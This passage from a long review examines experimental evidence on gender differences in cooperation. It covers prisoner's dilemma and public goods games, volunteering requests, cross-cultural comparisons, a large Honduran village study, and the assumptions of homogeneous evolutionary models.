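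Defection was most common among women who posed as men and men who posed as women when their partner was a woman. Drouvelis and colleagues suggest that these players chose the gender they thought would win their partner's trust. But the two groups chose opposite disguises for female partners, so at most one group could have been right about which gender women trust more. The groups may have held different beliefs about this, or people willing to lie may have been likely to defect whatever gender they presented. The researchers conclude that even brief opportunities to misrepresent gender could be extremely harmful to later cooperation, but their players made only one choice, immediately after the opportunity to lie.

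### Punishment and reward for the same act

People may also treat men and women differently after seeing how they acted. *Punishing defectors and rewarding cooperators* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2020) tested this by asking 544 participants to judge the players in a prisoner's dilemma. One player was called Anna or Adam, and the other was called "Participant B". Some judges could punish the players, and others could reward them. Each judge had 40 points, worth one US cent each. Those who could punish could, for example, spend one point to take three from a player. Judges said what they would do for each combination of the players' choices.

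How much judges spent depended heavily on what the players had done. On average, they spent 2.16 points punishing someone who defected against a cooperator, but only 0.38 punishing someone who defected against another defector. They spent 4.02 points rewarding a cooperator whose partner had defected and 2.07 rewarding one whose partner had cooperated. Capraro and Barcelo found no evidence for their predictions that judges would punish women more than men for defecting and reward women less for cooperating. Male and female judges did not differ in how they treated Anna and Adam.

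This experiment could have missed a modest bias. With about 136 judges in each condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.34 and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. The researchers also excluded 73% of the people who started, mostly for failing one of seven questions about the game. People who understand the rules well may judge strangers more even-handedly than others do.

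In another experiment, 253 participants rated a player's behaviour from one to five stars. Adam received an average of 4.22 stars for cooperating and Anna 4.21. For defecting, Adam received 2.92 and Anna 2.88. The margins of error rule out an average bias much larger than a quarter of a star. Two more experiments, with 331 and 310 participants, also found no discrimination when judges had no particular belief about the gender of the player's partner.

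Capraro and Barcelo cite one earlier experiment on the same question, by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2018). Participants played a repeated public goods game. In each round, they could join a same-sex or mixed-sex group and punish other members afterwards. Women and men received similar amounts of punishment. Punishment there could also encourage someone to contribute in later rounds, whereas Capraro and Barcelo's judges had no future dealings with the players.

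Equal treatment after a player has acted is compatible with the large differences that Bazazi and colleagues found beforehand. Their participants used gender to predict what a stranger would do, and treated men and women alike if they expected the same behaviour from them. Judges who already know what Anna or Adam did don't need to predict it, so a stereotype about who is likely to cooperate gives them no reason to treat the two differently.

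A stereotype about who *ought* to cooperate could still lead people to treat women and men differently. Capraro and Barcelo describe a study by Heilman and Chen (2005) in which women were penalised for failing to help colleagues and earned no credit for helping, while men earned credit for helping and were not penalised for failing to. This supports Rand's argument that people demand more unselfishness from women. The prisoner's dilemma may not trigger such demands, because people don't associate choosing whether to transfer a few cents to a stranger with women, though they may well associate helping a colleague with them.

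## Observers, rival groups and requests to volunteer

Capraro and Barcelo's judges treated men and women alike, but players may still choose differently when they know that others are watching, when their group faces a rival, or when they think somebody else will do the work. These conditions can change how a choice looks to other people, how much the player cares about the group, and what the player expects the others to do, without changing what the player earns from a given set of choices.

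### Watched by one's own group

In *Gender differences in cooperation with group membership*, Charness and Rustichini (2011) had people play a prisoner's dilemma in front of an audience. Each session had two groups in separate rooms, and the groups were both male, both female, or one of each. Everyone played once while their own group watched and once while the other group watched. Men cooperated substantially less often when their own group was watching than when the other group was, and women substantially more often.

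A player's own group always shared the player's gender, but in many sessions the other group did too, so the experiment doesn't simply compare same-sex with opposite-sex audiences. Because players had an audience both times, the experiment also doesn't show whether men's own group discouraged them from cooperating or the other group encouraged them. A round without an audience would help to answer this.

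Some evidence suggests that women's presence encourages men to cooperate. Tognetti, Dubois and colleagues (2016), in *Men increase contributions to a public good when under sexual competition*, found that single men contributed more when they knew a woman was present, while women and men in couples did not change their contributions. This could explain how the men in Charness and Rustichini's study behaved when the other group was female, but not when both groups were male.

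Charness and Rustichini suggest that players were signaling to their own group, with men wanting to look formidable and women wanting to look cooperative. Simpson and Van Vugt list four conditions for a costly signal. The act must involve a loss for the sender, be easy for others to see, lead them to treat the sender better, and be linked to a real quality that they value. The loss prevents people who lack the quality from faking it. A woman's cooperation in front of an audience meets at least the first two conditions, but a man's defection doesn't clearly meet the first, because defecting always earns him more points.

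The signalling account is also flexible, since it allows men and women to send different signals, and Charness and Rustichini offer it to explain a pattern they had already found. But it can be tested. If it is right, the effect should disappear when the audience can't tell who made which choice. Audiences should also think better of women who cooperated and men who defected, or treat them better afterwards.

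Changing the payoffs would provide another test of this account. In Kuwabara's Fear-of-Greed Dilemma, the only reason to defect is to protect oneself, which may look timid. A man who wants to look formidable should therefore cooperate more in that game when his own group is watching. If he cooperated less, that would be evidence against the account.

Simpson and Van Vugt draw a different prediction from signalling theory. They expect people, especially men, to cooperate more in front of the opposite sex because generosity attracts partners. The single men in Tognetti's study fit this prediction, but the women in Charness and Rustichini's study do not fit it well, since they cooperated most in front of their own all-female group.

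### Rival groups

An audience of teammates may also make a game feel like a contest between teams. According to the male-warrior hypothesis, conflicts between groups mattered more for men's reproductive success than for women's, so men evolved to cooperate more with their own group when it faces a rival.

Van Vugt, De Cremer and Janssen (2007) tested this idea in England with same-sex groups of six. As Bailey, Winegard and colleagues (2012) explain in *Sex differences in in-group cooperation vary dynamically with competitive conditions and outcomes*, each player started with the equivalent of about $4. If the group's contributions reached about $16, every member received about $8, including those who had given nothing. If the total fell short, contributors lost what they had given.

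The experimenters told some players that they were studying how well individual students performed at ten universities, and told others that they were comparing student groups at rival universities. The payoffs were the same in both conditions. Men contributed significantly more when they thought their group had rivals, while women contributed about the same amount either way. The result held both when players had to give all or nothing and when they could give any amount.

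Men may have contributed more when their group had a rival because they cared more about the group, or because they expected more from the other men. Expectations matter because the game has a threshold, like the one Cadsby and Maynes used. In the all-or-nothing version, if exactly three of the other five members contribute, a player who gives $4 secures the $8 bonus and ends up $4 better off. Otherwise, giving costs the player $4. A man who thinks each of the others has a 30% chance of contributing should expect to lose about $2.90 by giving, compared with $1.20 if he thinks the chance is 60%. A rival could therefore increase men's contributions by making them more confident in one another. However, in one of the experiments, men who thought they had rivals reported identifying more with their group, and this statistically accounted for at least part of their larger contributions.

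Bailey and colleagues repeated the experiment over three rounds with 354 students, 167 of them men, at a university in the American Midwest. Players had $3 each, and the group needed $12 for every member to receive a $5 bonus. In the rivalry condition, the screen showed the logos of the universities in the same athletic conference. The researchers decided in advance whether to tell players that their group had reached the threshold. This deceived the players, but it prevented them from influencing one another through the results.

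The first-round results provide only weak support for the original finding. Rivalry affected men and women differently when the researchers compared players who gave all $3 with everyone else (p = 0.04), but they found no significant difference when they analysed the amounts given. Van Vugt and colleagues had found the effect with both kinds of choice.

The experiment was also small for comparing rivalry's effects on men and women, with about 88 people for each combination of gender and condition. If about half of all players gave everything, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect on men exceeded the effect on women by at least about 30 percentage points. The researchers told players that the third round would determine their payment, so any who knew this from the start had no money at stake in the first round.

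In the later rounds, after hearing that their group had won the bonus, men with rivals contributed less and men without rivals contributed more. Women's contributions after a win were similar with or without rivals. Bailey and colleagues suggest that men sacrifice only as much as their group needs to compete successfully.

That explanation is plausible, but Belinchón, Polo and colleagues (2024) derived a different prediction from the same hypothesis in *The effect of intergroup competition outcome on ingroup cooperation*. They expected repeated contests to increase cooperation whatever the outcome of the previous contest, because the group's status would still be at risk. If the hypothesis fits both men who relax after winning and men who don't, neither result is a strong test of it.

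Evidence about the underlying biology is also mixed. *The Male Warrior Hypothesis* reports an experiment in which conflict between groups again promoted cooperation within them. The researchers also predicted that men's behavior would be related to indirect signs of their testosterone levels during development, but only one sign, muscle mass, seemed to fit.

It is also unclear whether men in such experiments want to help their own group or harm the other one. Yamagishi and Mifune (2009), in *Social Exchange and Coalition in Intra-Group Cooperation and Inter-Group Competition*, had 133 students play a prisoner's dilemma with a member of their own group and with a member of another. When players had no reason to expect special treatment from their own group, only men still favoured it. Their favouritism came from cooperation within the group rather than competition with the other one, which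 suggests that loyalty motivated them more than hostility did.

Even if rivalry had a reliable effect, that would not show that the effect evolved. Boys may learn to value team loyalty more than girls do, as social role theory would suggest. The choice of rival could also matter. If the men in the Midwestern experiment followed college sports more closely than the women did, the logos would have meant more to the men. Researchers could test this by using several kinds of rivalry, including some that women care about at least as much as men do. Both public goods experiments put students in same-sex groups, so they don't show how men and women respond to a rival when they are on the same side.

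### Waiting for someone to volunteer

In many groups, one person has to do a job that everyone wants done but would rather leave to someone else, such as writing a report or serving on a committee. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) modelled this problem as a game in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*. Three anonymous players have two minutes in which any of them can volunteer by clicking a button, and the round ends as soon as someone does.

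| | Volunteer earns | Each other player earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One player volunteers** | $1.25 | $2.00 | $5.25 |
| **Nobody volunteers** | – | $1.00 | $3.00 |

The game differs from a prisoner's dilemma because defecting isn't always the best choice. A player earns 25 cents more by volunteering if nobody else will, but 75 cents more by waiting if somebody else will. In this respect the game is closer to the snowdrift game, so volunteering rates are not directly comparable with cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma.

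Even players who care only about money need to guess what the others will do. Suppose everyone waits until the last second, and the computer picks one volunteer at random if several players click at once. A player then earns more on average by clicking if the chance that neither of the other two will click is above about 60%.

In the first experiment, 82 men and 68 women at the University of Pittsburgh played ten rounds in changing groups. They could see that the room contained both men and women, but not who was in their group. Groups found a volunteer in 84% of rounds, usually in the last two seconds. Women volunteered 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times, a significant difference. Assuming that men's and women's groups succeeded equally often, volunteering more often cost each woman about 80 cents, or 5% of average earnings in the game.

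A fixed preference could explain the gap if women were more altruistic, more agreeable or less willing to risk that nobody would volunteer. Babcock and colleagues measured these traits, along with willingness to go against the group, but adjusting for them reduced the gap only from 11 to 9 percentage points. Since questionnaires measure such traits imperfectly, the researchers then ran the same experiment in single-sex sessions, with 66 women and 51 men. Women volunteered 2.71 times on average and men 2.67 times.

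The belief explanation fits this result well. If everyone expects women to volunteer more often than men, women in an all-female group have more reason to wait for someone else to volunteer, and men in an all-male group have less. In a fifth experiment, with 42 participants, the researchers found no sign that women were more generous than men or that people were more generous towards men. This counts against the idea that women volunteered more in mixed groups because they, or people in general, wanted to help men.

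However, the gap would have narrowed in same-sex groups even if nobody's willingness to volunteer had changed. Only one person can volunteer in each round, so a willing woman in a mixed group often spares a less willing man from volunteering, whereas in an all-female group she can only spare other women.

Suppose everyone decides in the last second, and women are willing to volunteer in 56% of rounds and men in 38%. In mixed sessions, women would volunteer about 3.4 times and men 2.3 times, as they did in the experiment. If they were just as willing in same-sex sessions, women would volunteer about 3.0 times and men 2.5 times, so the gap would shrink by about half.

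The groups' success rates provide a better test. If willingness stayed fixed at these levels, all-female groups would find a volunteer in 91% of rounds and all-male groups in 76%. The actual rates were 81% and 80%, which supports the belief explanation. However, the experiment had only three sessions of each kind and the same people played all ten rounds, so the evidence is good but less decisive than the complete disappearance of the gap might suggest.

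### Who gets asked, and who agrees

Babcock and colleagues' third experiment added a fourth player, who saw photographs of the other three and asked one of them to volunteer. This player earned $2 if anyone volunteered and $1 if nobody did, and so had a financial incentive to ask the person most likely to agree. All 80 participants chose whom they would ask before learning whether they were the fourth player.

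In mixed groups, the fourth player had a 39% chance of asking a given woman to volunteer, compared with 27% for a given man. Fourth players of both genders asked women more often. Women volunteered after 76% of the requests they received, and men after 51%. Men and women who received no request both volunteered 14% of the time.

Over the ten rounds, women received an average of 11.1 requests and men 8.7, counting the choices of participants who didn't end up in the asking role. This gap was significant in a simple comparison of individuals (p < 0.01), but less certain in an analysis that allowed for similarities within each of the four sessions (p = 0.07). The gender gap in agreeing to requests was clearer.

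A request can change behaviour even if players are equally generous. Once everyone sees that the fourth player has asked a particular person, the other two can reasonably wait, which gives the person asked more reason to volunteer. If players also expect women to agree more often than men, they will wait more confidently after someone asks a woman. But women may find it harder to refuse a direct request, or expect more criticism for refusing. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so its results on who agreed are weaker evidence about players' beliefs than its results on who was likely to be asked.

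The researchers measured beliefs more directly by paying 147 other participants to predict who had volunteered in an earlier mixed session. When these participants named the most likely volunteer in a group of one woman and two men, they chose the woman 47% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if gender made no difference. But when they gave probabilities, they rated women only about 2 percentage points more likely to volunteer than men, while the actual gap was 11 points. Participants in Bazazi and colleagues' study instead greatly overestimated how much more women would cooperate than men.

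A small difference in beliefs could still produce a large difference in behaviour. If players think women are slightly more likely to volunteer, men may wait a little longer, which gives women a reason to volunteer more often and strengthens the original belief. Babcock and colleagues also suggest that their payment rule encouraged participants to report probabilities that were closer together than their true beliefs. But they found a similarly small gap with another method, so it is unclear whether beliefs can explain the whole difference in behaviour.

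The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. When a large American university emailed 3,271 faculty members asking them to volunteer for faculty senate committees, 7.0% of the women and 2.6% of the men agreed. The gap remained after adjustment for rank and broad field. However, the women may have been more interested in the committees, an explanation that doesn't apply to the laboratory task of clicking a button.

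### Beliefs when everyone has to agree

Cason, Gangadharan and Grossman (2022), in *Gender, beliefs, and coordination with externalities*, studied a game in which players need to make the same choice instead of leaving the work to one person. Three decision-makers each chose between two options that also affected a fourth person, who had no say:

| | Each decision-maker earns | Fourth person earns |
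|---|---|---|
| **All three choose the kind option** | 5 | 4 |
| **All three choose the unkind option** | 7 | −16 |
| **Their choices don't match** | 0 | 0 |

Someone who prefers the unkind option should still choose the kind one if the other two group members will choose it. A belief that women are kinder could therefore make groups with more women behave more kindly, even if men and women had the same preferences. In Babcock's game, by contrast, expecting others to do the right thing is a reason not to do it oneself.

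The main experiment had 208 students, of whom 156 were decision-makers. They played twelve rounds in groups with different numbers of men and women, and could exchange messages for a minute before each choice. In nine rounds, the screen showed the other decision-makers' gender and season of birth. The researchers included the season so that gender would not stand out.

To measure preferences, the researchers also had each decision-maker choose between the two outcomes without needing to match anyone. In this task, 49% of men and 41% of women chose the kind outcome, but the difference was not significant. Yet when participants guessed how earlier players had behaved in the group game, 64% thought women had been kinder and 13% thought men had. On average, they expected about 30% of men in all-male groups and 48% of women in all-female groups to choose the kind option.

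All-female groups chose the kind option more often than all-male groups, but the unadjusted gap was only 6 percentage points and not significant. It grew to a significant 18 points after the researchers adjusted for members' choices in the individual task and for characteristics such as attitudes to risk and field of study. Majority-female groups were 7.5 points more likely to choose the kind option before adjustment and 14 points more likely after it, and both differences were significant. Members' own preferences mattered more, as each additional member who had chosen the kind option in the individual task raised the group's chance of choosing it by 27 to 29 points.

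Cason and colleagues think beliefs probably explain the effect of gender, since they found no difference in individual preferences. Another possible explanation is that the discussion differed in groups with more women. In their messages, women agreed more often with other members' proposals and mentioned money less often.

The rounds that hid players' gender could help distinguish these explanations. If beliefs about gender were responsible, the number of women should have mattered only when players could see it. The researchers obtained similar results when they analysed only the rounds that showed gender, but this doesn't establish that the effect disappeared when gender was hidden. The rounds that hid gender included only 156 group decisions, probably too few to tell an effect of 5 to 7 points per additional woman from no effect.

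## Differences between societies, and gender beside other characteristics

In Babcock's and Cason's experiments, people expected women to be somewhat more helpful than men. They must have brought this expectation to the experiments, and people who grew up with other gender roles might expect something else. If such expectations shape cooperation, the gap between how much men and women cooperate should vary between societies.

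### What social role theory predicts

In *Gender as a Factor Determining Declarations to Cooperate and Cooperative Behaviour*, Markowska-Przybyła and Ramsey (2018) trace the theory's argument to the positions that men and women hold in society. For example, if mostly women look after children and sick relatives, people come to see concern for others as feminine, and women learn to behave accordingly. Women also know that others expect this of them, which reinforces the pattern. If the theory is right, women should cooperate more than men, and the difference should shrink as men and women come to share the same roles.

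Unequal roles could also have the opposite effect. Pansini, Shi and Wang (2016), in *Women Tend to Defect in a Social Dilemma Game in Southwest China*, argue that women with little economic power expect a poor return from cooperation and therefore defect. Both accounts predict a small gap in equal societies, but they predict opposite gaps in unequal ones. A single experiment in a traditional society is therefore a weak test, because supporters of the theory could explain greater cooperation by either gender.

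Spadaro, Jin and Balliet provided a better test by comparing 20 industrialised societies, in the meta-analysis that found almost no average gap between men and women. They preregistered the test, recording their predictions and methods before analysing the data. The gap was unrelated to a society's gender equality or economic development.

That result is evidence against a strong link, but the test could easily have missed a weaker one. There are only 20 levels of equality to compare, however many experiments were run in each society, so a correlation has to be about 0.6 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Industrialised societies probably also differ less in the roles of men and women than societies worldwide do. If inequality makes women more cooperative in some societies and less in others, researchers looking for a simple trend would find nothing.

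### Experiments in single societies

In Pansini's experiment, 125 male and 115 female students in Kunming, in southwest China, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on computers. Two players who both cooperated earned 1 point each, and two who both defected earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector gained 3 points and the cooperator lost 2. Players could also pay to punish their partner. After each round, the same two players had a 75% chance of playing another, so even a selfish player had a reason to cooperate. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects, cooperating throughout earns about 4 points on average, while defecting immediately earns 3.

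Men cooperated 34% of the time and women 24%. Women already defected more often in the first round, when they knew nothing about their partner's behaviour. Men were also more likely than women to cooperate after their partner had cooperated.

Pansini and colleagues attribute the gap to women's lower status, noting that Chinese women earn about 75% of what men earn in the same job. But they didn't report measuring what players expected from their partners, so their explanation remains untested. As support, they cite the Mosuo, a minority in the same province whose women manage most family resources. Mosuo women took more risks than people in neighbouring communities, but they gave less than Mosuo men in a dictator game. That result gives little reason to think that power makes women more cooperative.

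The repeated game may explain the result better than the country does, since Balliet and colleagues found that men generally cooperate more than women in repeated games. Their meta-analysis also included eleven studies from Japan, one from Singapore and one from Taiwan, and Pansini and colleagues report that these showed no gender difference.

*Sex differences in cooperativeness* reports an experiment with 97 male and 97 female Buryat students, whose society has strong patriarchal traditions. They sat facing one another in same-sex groups of four and played three rounds of a public goods game. Each then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with four new partners of the same sex. Men's and women's total contributions to the public good did not differ significantly (p = 0.14), and in the prisoner's dilemma men cooperated 45.9% of the time and women 43.3%. These averages don't support the researchers'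 conclusion that men cooperated more in both games.

The researchers point out that women cooperated significantly less than half the time, while men's rate did not differ significantly from half. This doesn't establish that women cooperated less than men. The gap between them was 2.6 percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of about 3.6 points if all choices were independent. The standard error is probably larger than that, because partners who could see each other tended to make the same choice.

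Buryat men and women differed more clearly in how consistent their choices were. In the public goods game, 36% of men and 21% of women gave at least three quarters of their tokens in every round. Women were more likely to contribute generously in one round and almost nothing in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, half of the men made the same choice with all four partners, compared with 29% of the women. These results fit Thöni's finding that more men than women are at the extremes. However, the researchers chose their category thresholds to suit the contributions in this study. They also recruited only men in the first two weeks and only women in the next two, so anything that changed between those periods could have added to the difference.

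Markowska-Przybyła and Ramsey ran a much larger experiment with 1,119 women and 421 men at universities across Poland. The students played a one-shot public goods game with the same group size and multiplier as the Munich experiment. Women gave 60.5% of their money on average and men 58%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval runs from men giving about 0.6 points more to women giving about 5.6 points more. This result makes a large gap unlikely but is compatible with the four-point lead for women that Capraro found among Americans.

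Among the Polish students, as in Munich, men were more than twice as likely as women to give nothing (6.4% versus 2.8%). But Polish women gave about 22 percentage points more of their endowment than Munich women, and Polish men gave about 31 points more than Munich men. The samples differed in more than nationality, and the Polish students also played other games in the same session. Even so, the differences between the samples are much larger than the gender gap in either one.

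Surveys are an imperfect substitute for games. In the Polish study, women reported more trust in other people than men did, but men sent more money in a trust game. A society's gender roles may influence how people describe themselves more than how they play.

### The same game in several countries

Dorrough and Glöckner's experiment in 12 countries avoids the problem of comparing different games. According to *Sex differences in cooperativeness*, men cooperated more than women overall, but there was almost no difference in Germany, the United States or Venezuela. Men cooperated markedly more than women in Japan, and Russia was the only country where women tended to cooperate more.

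Many of these differences could be due to chance. The experiment had about 200 participants per country, so the estimated gap in each country has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations. Even if the true gap were identical in all 12 countries, the highest and lowest estimates would typically differ by almost half a standard deviation, much more than the average gap in either meta-analysis. The eleven earlier Japanese studies without a gender difference are another reason for caution about Japan.

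*Gender and Cooperation in Children* compares Colombia with Sweden, which ranks much higher for gender equality. The 823 children, mostly aged 9 to 12, played in pairs during physical education classes. Each child carried ten balls, one at a time, to either a private or a public bin. A ball in the private bin earned that child 3 points, while a ball in the public bin earned each child in the pair 2 points.

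| Balls in the public bin | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| **Colombia** | 4.46 | 3.54 |
| **Sweden** | 3.98 | 4.55 |

Boys cooperated more than girls in Colombia, and girls cooperated slightly more than boys in Sweden. But after the researchers corrected for running 12 tests, only the difference between Colombian and Swedish girls remained significant. There was weaker evidence that the gender gap differed between the countries. This difference was marginally significant at first, but in one of two statistical models it disappeared after adjustment for age and attitudes to risk.

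If the difference between Colombian and Swedish girls is real, gender equality is only one possible reason for it. In *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues list other proposed influences on cooperation between strangers, including the rule of law, religion and trust. Colombia and Sweden differ in many such ways, and comparing only two countries cannot separate the effects of these influences. An experiment in India, which the researchers cite, found that adults cooperated more in a matrilineal society than in two patriarchal ones. That difference came mainly from the men, whereas the difference between Colombia and Sweden came from the girls.

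Studies covering more societies have not found a common pattern. House, Silk and McAuliffe (2023), in *No strong evidence for universal gender differences*, used existing data on children aged 4 to 15 to study helpfulness in 14 societies and fairness in seven. They found no strong evidence of a gender difference that develops in every society. Their tasks measured preferences for equality, so the results apply only indirectly to social dilemmas. Fox and colleagues also consider the evidence for universal gender differences in helpful behaviour unconvincing.

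### Chance, design or society?

The absence of a universal difference could mean that each society has its own gender gap, or that the true gap is small everywhere and the studies are noisy. The results so far vary widely:

| Participants | Game | Men's cooperation minus women's, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Students in southwest China | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | +10 |
| Children in Colombia | One-shot, in pairs | +9 |
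| Buryat students | One-shot prisoner's dilemma, face to face | +3 |
| Students in Poland | One-shot public goods game | −2.5 |
| Online workers in the United States | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | −4.5 |
| Children in Sweden | One-shot, in pairs | −6 |
| School students in Aragón, Spain | Repeated game with several neighbours | −7 |
| Students in Munich | One-shot public goods game | −11 |

The effects of society are hard to separate from those of experimental design because almost every study used its own version of a social dilemma. Men cooperated more than women in China, possibly because the game was repeated, but girls cooperated more than boys in the repeated game that Molina and colleagues ran in Spain. This contrast might reflect a difference between the countries, or only that the Chinese students, unlike the Spanish students, could retaliate against a particular partner.

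Capraro's 31 studies all used similar games with participants from one country, so they show roughly how much results can vary by chance alone. The studies averaged about 236 participants. In a study of that size, the gap between men's and women's cooperation rates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If women's true rate were 3.6 points higher in every study, men would still cooperate more in over a quarter of them. A researcher who ran each study in a different country could easily mistake this chance variation for cultural differences.

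Showing that two societies have different gender gaps takes a much larger sample than most of these studies had. If about half of all players cooperate and the true gaps differ by 10 percentage points, researchers need almost 1,600 people in each society to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chance could therefore explain much of the variation in the table, though probably not all of it. For instance, the gap in women's defection in China and Capraro's gap in the opposite direction were both highly significant, but those two studies differed in design as well as society.

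### Villagers in Honduras

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports one of the largest cooperation experiments outside a laboratory. Between June 2022 and June 2023, 2,591 people from 134 villages in western Honduras played ten rounds of a public goods game. The researchers randomly divided each village's participants into anonymous groups of five, which stayed together throughout.

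Each player received 12 lempiras per round and chose how much to put into a shared pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. A player therefore got back 0.4 lempiras for every lempira contributed, the same return as in Munich. After each round, players saw the group's result and their own earnings. They did not know how many rounds there would be. Their total earnings ranged from about 98 to 290 lempiras, in a region where a typical cash income is about 50 lempiras a day.

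Players contributed 6.4 lempiras per round on average. Men gave 0.57 lempiras more than women (95% interval 0.33 to 0.80), after adjustment for age, schooling, religion, friendships and other characteristics. The adjustment also held each player's previous contribution constant, which understates any lasting difference. Correcting for this raises the gap to about 0.65 lempiras, or 5% of the endowment. Capraro found a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction.

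The repeated game is again a possible reason, as is village life. Papamichalis and colleagues suggest that men may have more freedom to spend household money, or that local norms may encourage men to give publicly. In a smaller sample, they adjusted for whether people were financially autonomous. Financially autonomous people gave 1.34 lempiras more than others, but the gender gap did not shrink. This is weak evidence against the household-money explanation, because the wide margin of error suggests that one of the two groups made up only a few per cent of the sample.

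The researchers also report that men responded more than women to what the rest of their group had done. In one model, players gave 0.70 lempiras more for each extra lempira that the others had contributed on average in the previous round, and men's response was 0.08 higher than women's. That difference is small compared with the variation between statistical models, whose estimates of the overall response ranged from almost zero to about one. Among the Buryat students, by contrast, women changed their contributions more from round to round than men did.

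Papamichalis and colleagues found that men in Honduras were less likely than women to be free-riders. Furtner and colleagues, in Munich, found more free-riders among men and more conditional cooperators among women. Women also contributed more than men in Munich and in the 1996 experiment by Seguino, Stevens and Lutz. Papamichalis and colleagues cite both studies as agreeing with their findings about men, but neither supports them well. The Honduran and Munich classifications are not strictly comparable, because Papamichalis and colleagues inferred types from play over ten rounds instead of using contribution schedules. Even so, the Honduran results are better read as an exception to the European pattern than as a confirmation of it.

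### Friends, schooling and religion

Pedrazzini and colleagues identify nine factors that influence cooperation. Gender is one of five that concern individuals, along with social status, identification with the group, values and personality, and trust. The other four concern how a group is organised, and include communication and incentives. Such a list doesn't show how much each factor matters. The most useful evidence on that comes from experiments that measured several characteristics at once.

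Before the game in Honduras, the researchers asked people about themselves and mapped the friendships in each village. The table uses their main statistical model and, for friendships and schooling, compares people two standard deviations apart. This is roughly equivalent to comparing two groups of similar size, such as men and women.

| Comparison | Extra contribution per round, in lempiras | 95% interval |
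|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.80 |
| No religion compared with Catholic | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| About five more levels of schooling | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Nine more friends | 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.52 |
| Protestant compared with Catholic | 0.20 | −0.07 to 0.46 |
| Short of food compared with not | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Gender had the largest estimated effect in this model, about twice that of friendships or schooling. A person would need about 19 more friends to match the gap between men and women, and the average participant named only seven. But the intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. None of these characteristics was randomly assigned, and schooling or friendships may reflect other differences, such as income or social standing.

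These characteristics left most of the variation in cooperation unexplained. After adjustment for them, players' usual contributions still had a standard deviation of 2.1 lempiras, almost four times the gender gap. Gender accounted for less than 2% of the lasting differences between people. If a man and a woman were alike on the other measures, the man would have the higher usual contribution about 58% of the time. The village mattered more than gender. Average contributions had a standard deviation of 0.58 lempiras across villages, so villages two standard deviations apart differed by about 1.2 lempiras, twice the gap between men and women.

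### A partner's nationality and gender

The Honduran players knew nothing about the individual members of their group. *Nationality dominates gender in decision-making in the Dictator and Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2021) reports an experiment in which players saw their partner's nationality, indicated by a flag, and gender, indicated by hair length. The 479 participants were online workers, 173 from India and 306 from the United States. They played for no real money, each with four imaginary partners: an Indian woman, an Indian man, an American woman and an American man.

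In the dictator game, a partner's nationality clearly mattered more than their gender. When dividing $10, participants gave about 43 cents more to partners of their own nationality than to others, but only about 10 cents more to women than to men.

The prisoner's dilemma results are less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. Participants cooperated more with partners of their own nationality and had no significant preference for partners of their own gender. But both men and women cooperated more with women, as in Bazazi's and Cigarini's experiments. They also expected more cooperation from women and from people of their own nationality.

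The paper's statistical table appears to be mislabelled. Its coefficients match the written results only if they refer to the odds of defecting, with Indian and female players as the baseline. The table below uses that reading and converts the coefficients into approximate percentage points, assuming about half of all choices were cooperative.

| Comparison in the prisoner's dilemma | Approximate difference in cooperation |
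|---|---|
| Indian compared with American participants | 21 points |
| Partner of one's own nationality compared with the other | 7 points |
| Female compared with male partner | 5 points |
| Female compared with male participants | 4 points (not significant) |
| Partner of one's own gender compared with the other | 2 points (not significant) |

A partner's gender therefore mattered almost as much as whether the partner shared the participant's nationality, and the experiment was too small to show which mattered more. Nationality dominated only in that people favoured their own nationality but didn't reliably favour their own gender.

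The mislabelling would also explain a result that surprised the researchers. People with a stronger unconscious preference for their own nationality seemed less likely to cooperate with partners of the same nationality. If the coefficients refer to defection, these people were more likely to cooperate with such partners, just as they gave them more in the dictator game.

By far the largest difference was between Indian and American participants, about five times the gap between women and men. The online workers in each country are an unusual group, and two imaginary dollars may mean different things to them, so this result doesn't show that Indians in general are more cooperative. The effects of a partner's nationality and gender are more reliable, since every participant played with all four partners. But seeing the four in a row made the contrast obvious, and participants lost no money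 by favouring a compatriot or a woman.

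## When a model can treat all players as alike

The Honduran villagers differed from one another far more than men differed from women. Yet most mathematical models of cooperation are homogeneous, meaning that all players follow the same rule of behaviour and differ at most in their current action. The error in such a model depends on how much people differ, and also on who interacts with whom and how players respond to one another.

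### What the standard models assume

Evolutionary models describe how cooperation spreads or dies out when people copy successful behaviour. In the simplest version, the population is very large, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and all players face the same payoffs. If x is the share of players who cooperate, the standard "replicator" equation is

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff).

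With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a cooperator earns 1 + 2x on average and a defector earns 2 + 2x, where x is the share of players who cooperate. Cooperators always average 1 less than defectors, so cooperation shrinks towards zero unless everyone cooperates at the start.

Chen, Fu and colleagues point out in *Evolutionary game dynamics in inhomogeneous populations* that this approach treats players as identical in how they change their behaviour, although real individuals differ in sex, age and strength. Models of public goods games often also give all players the same endowment and influence on the outcome. An average-player model of an experiment makes a similar simplification by replacing the participants with one representative player who behaves as they do on average.

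### When averages are enough

Suppose that each player in a public goods game contributes

a + b × (last round's average contribution).

The number a is what the player would give if nobody had contributed in the last round, and b is how much more they give for each extra point in the average. A free-rider has a = 0 and b = 0. Both numbers can vary from person to person in any way.

If everyone responds to the average of the whole population, adding up all the contributions and dividing by the number of players gives

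next average = (average a) + (average b) × (last average).

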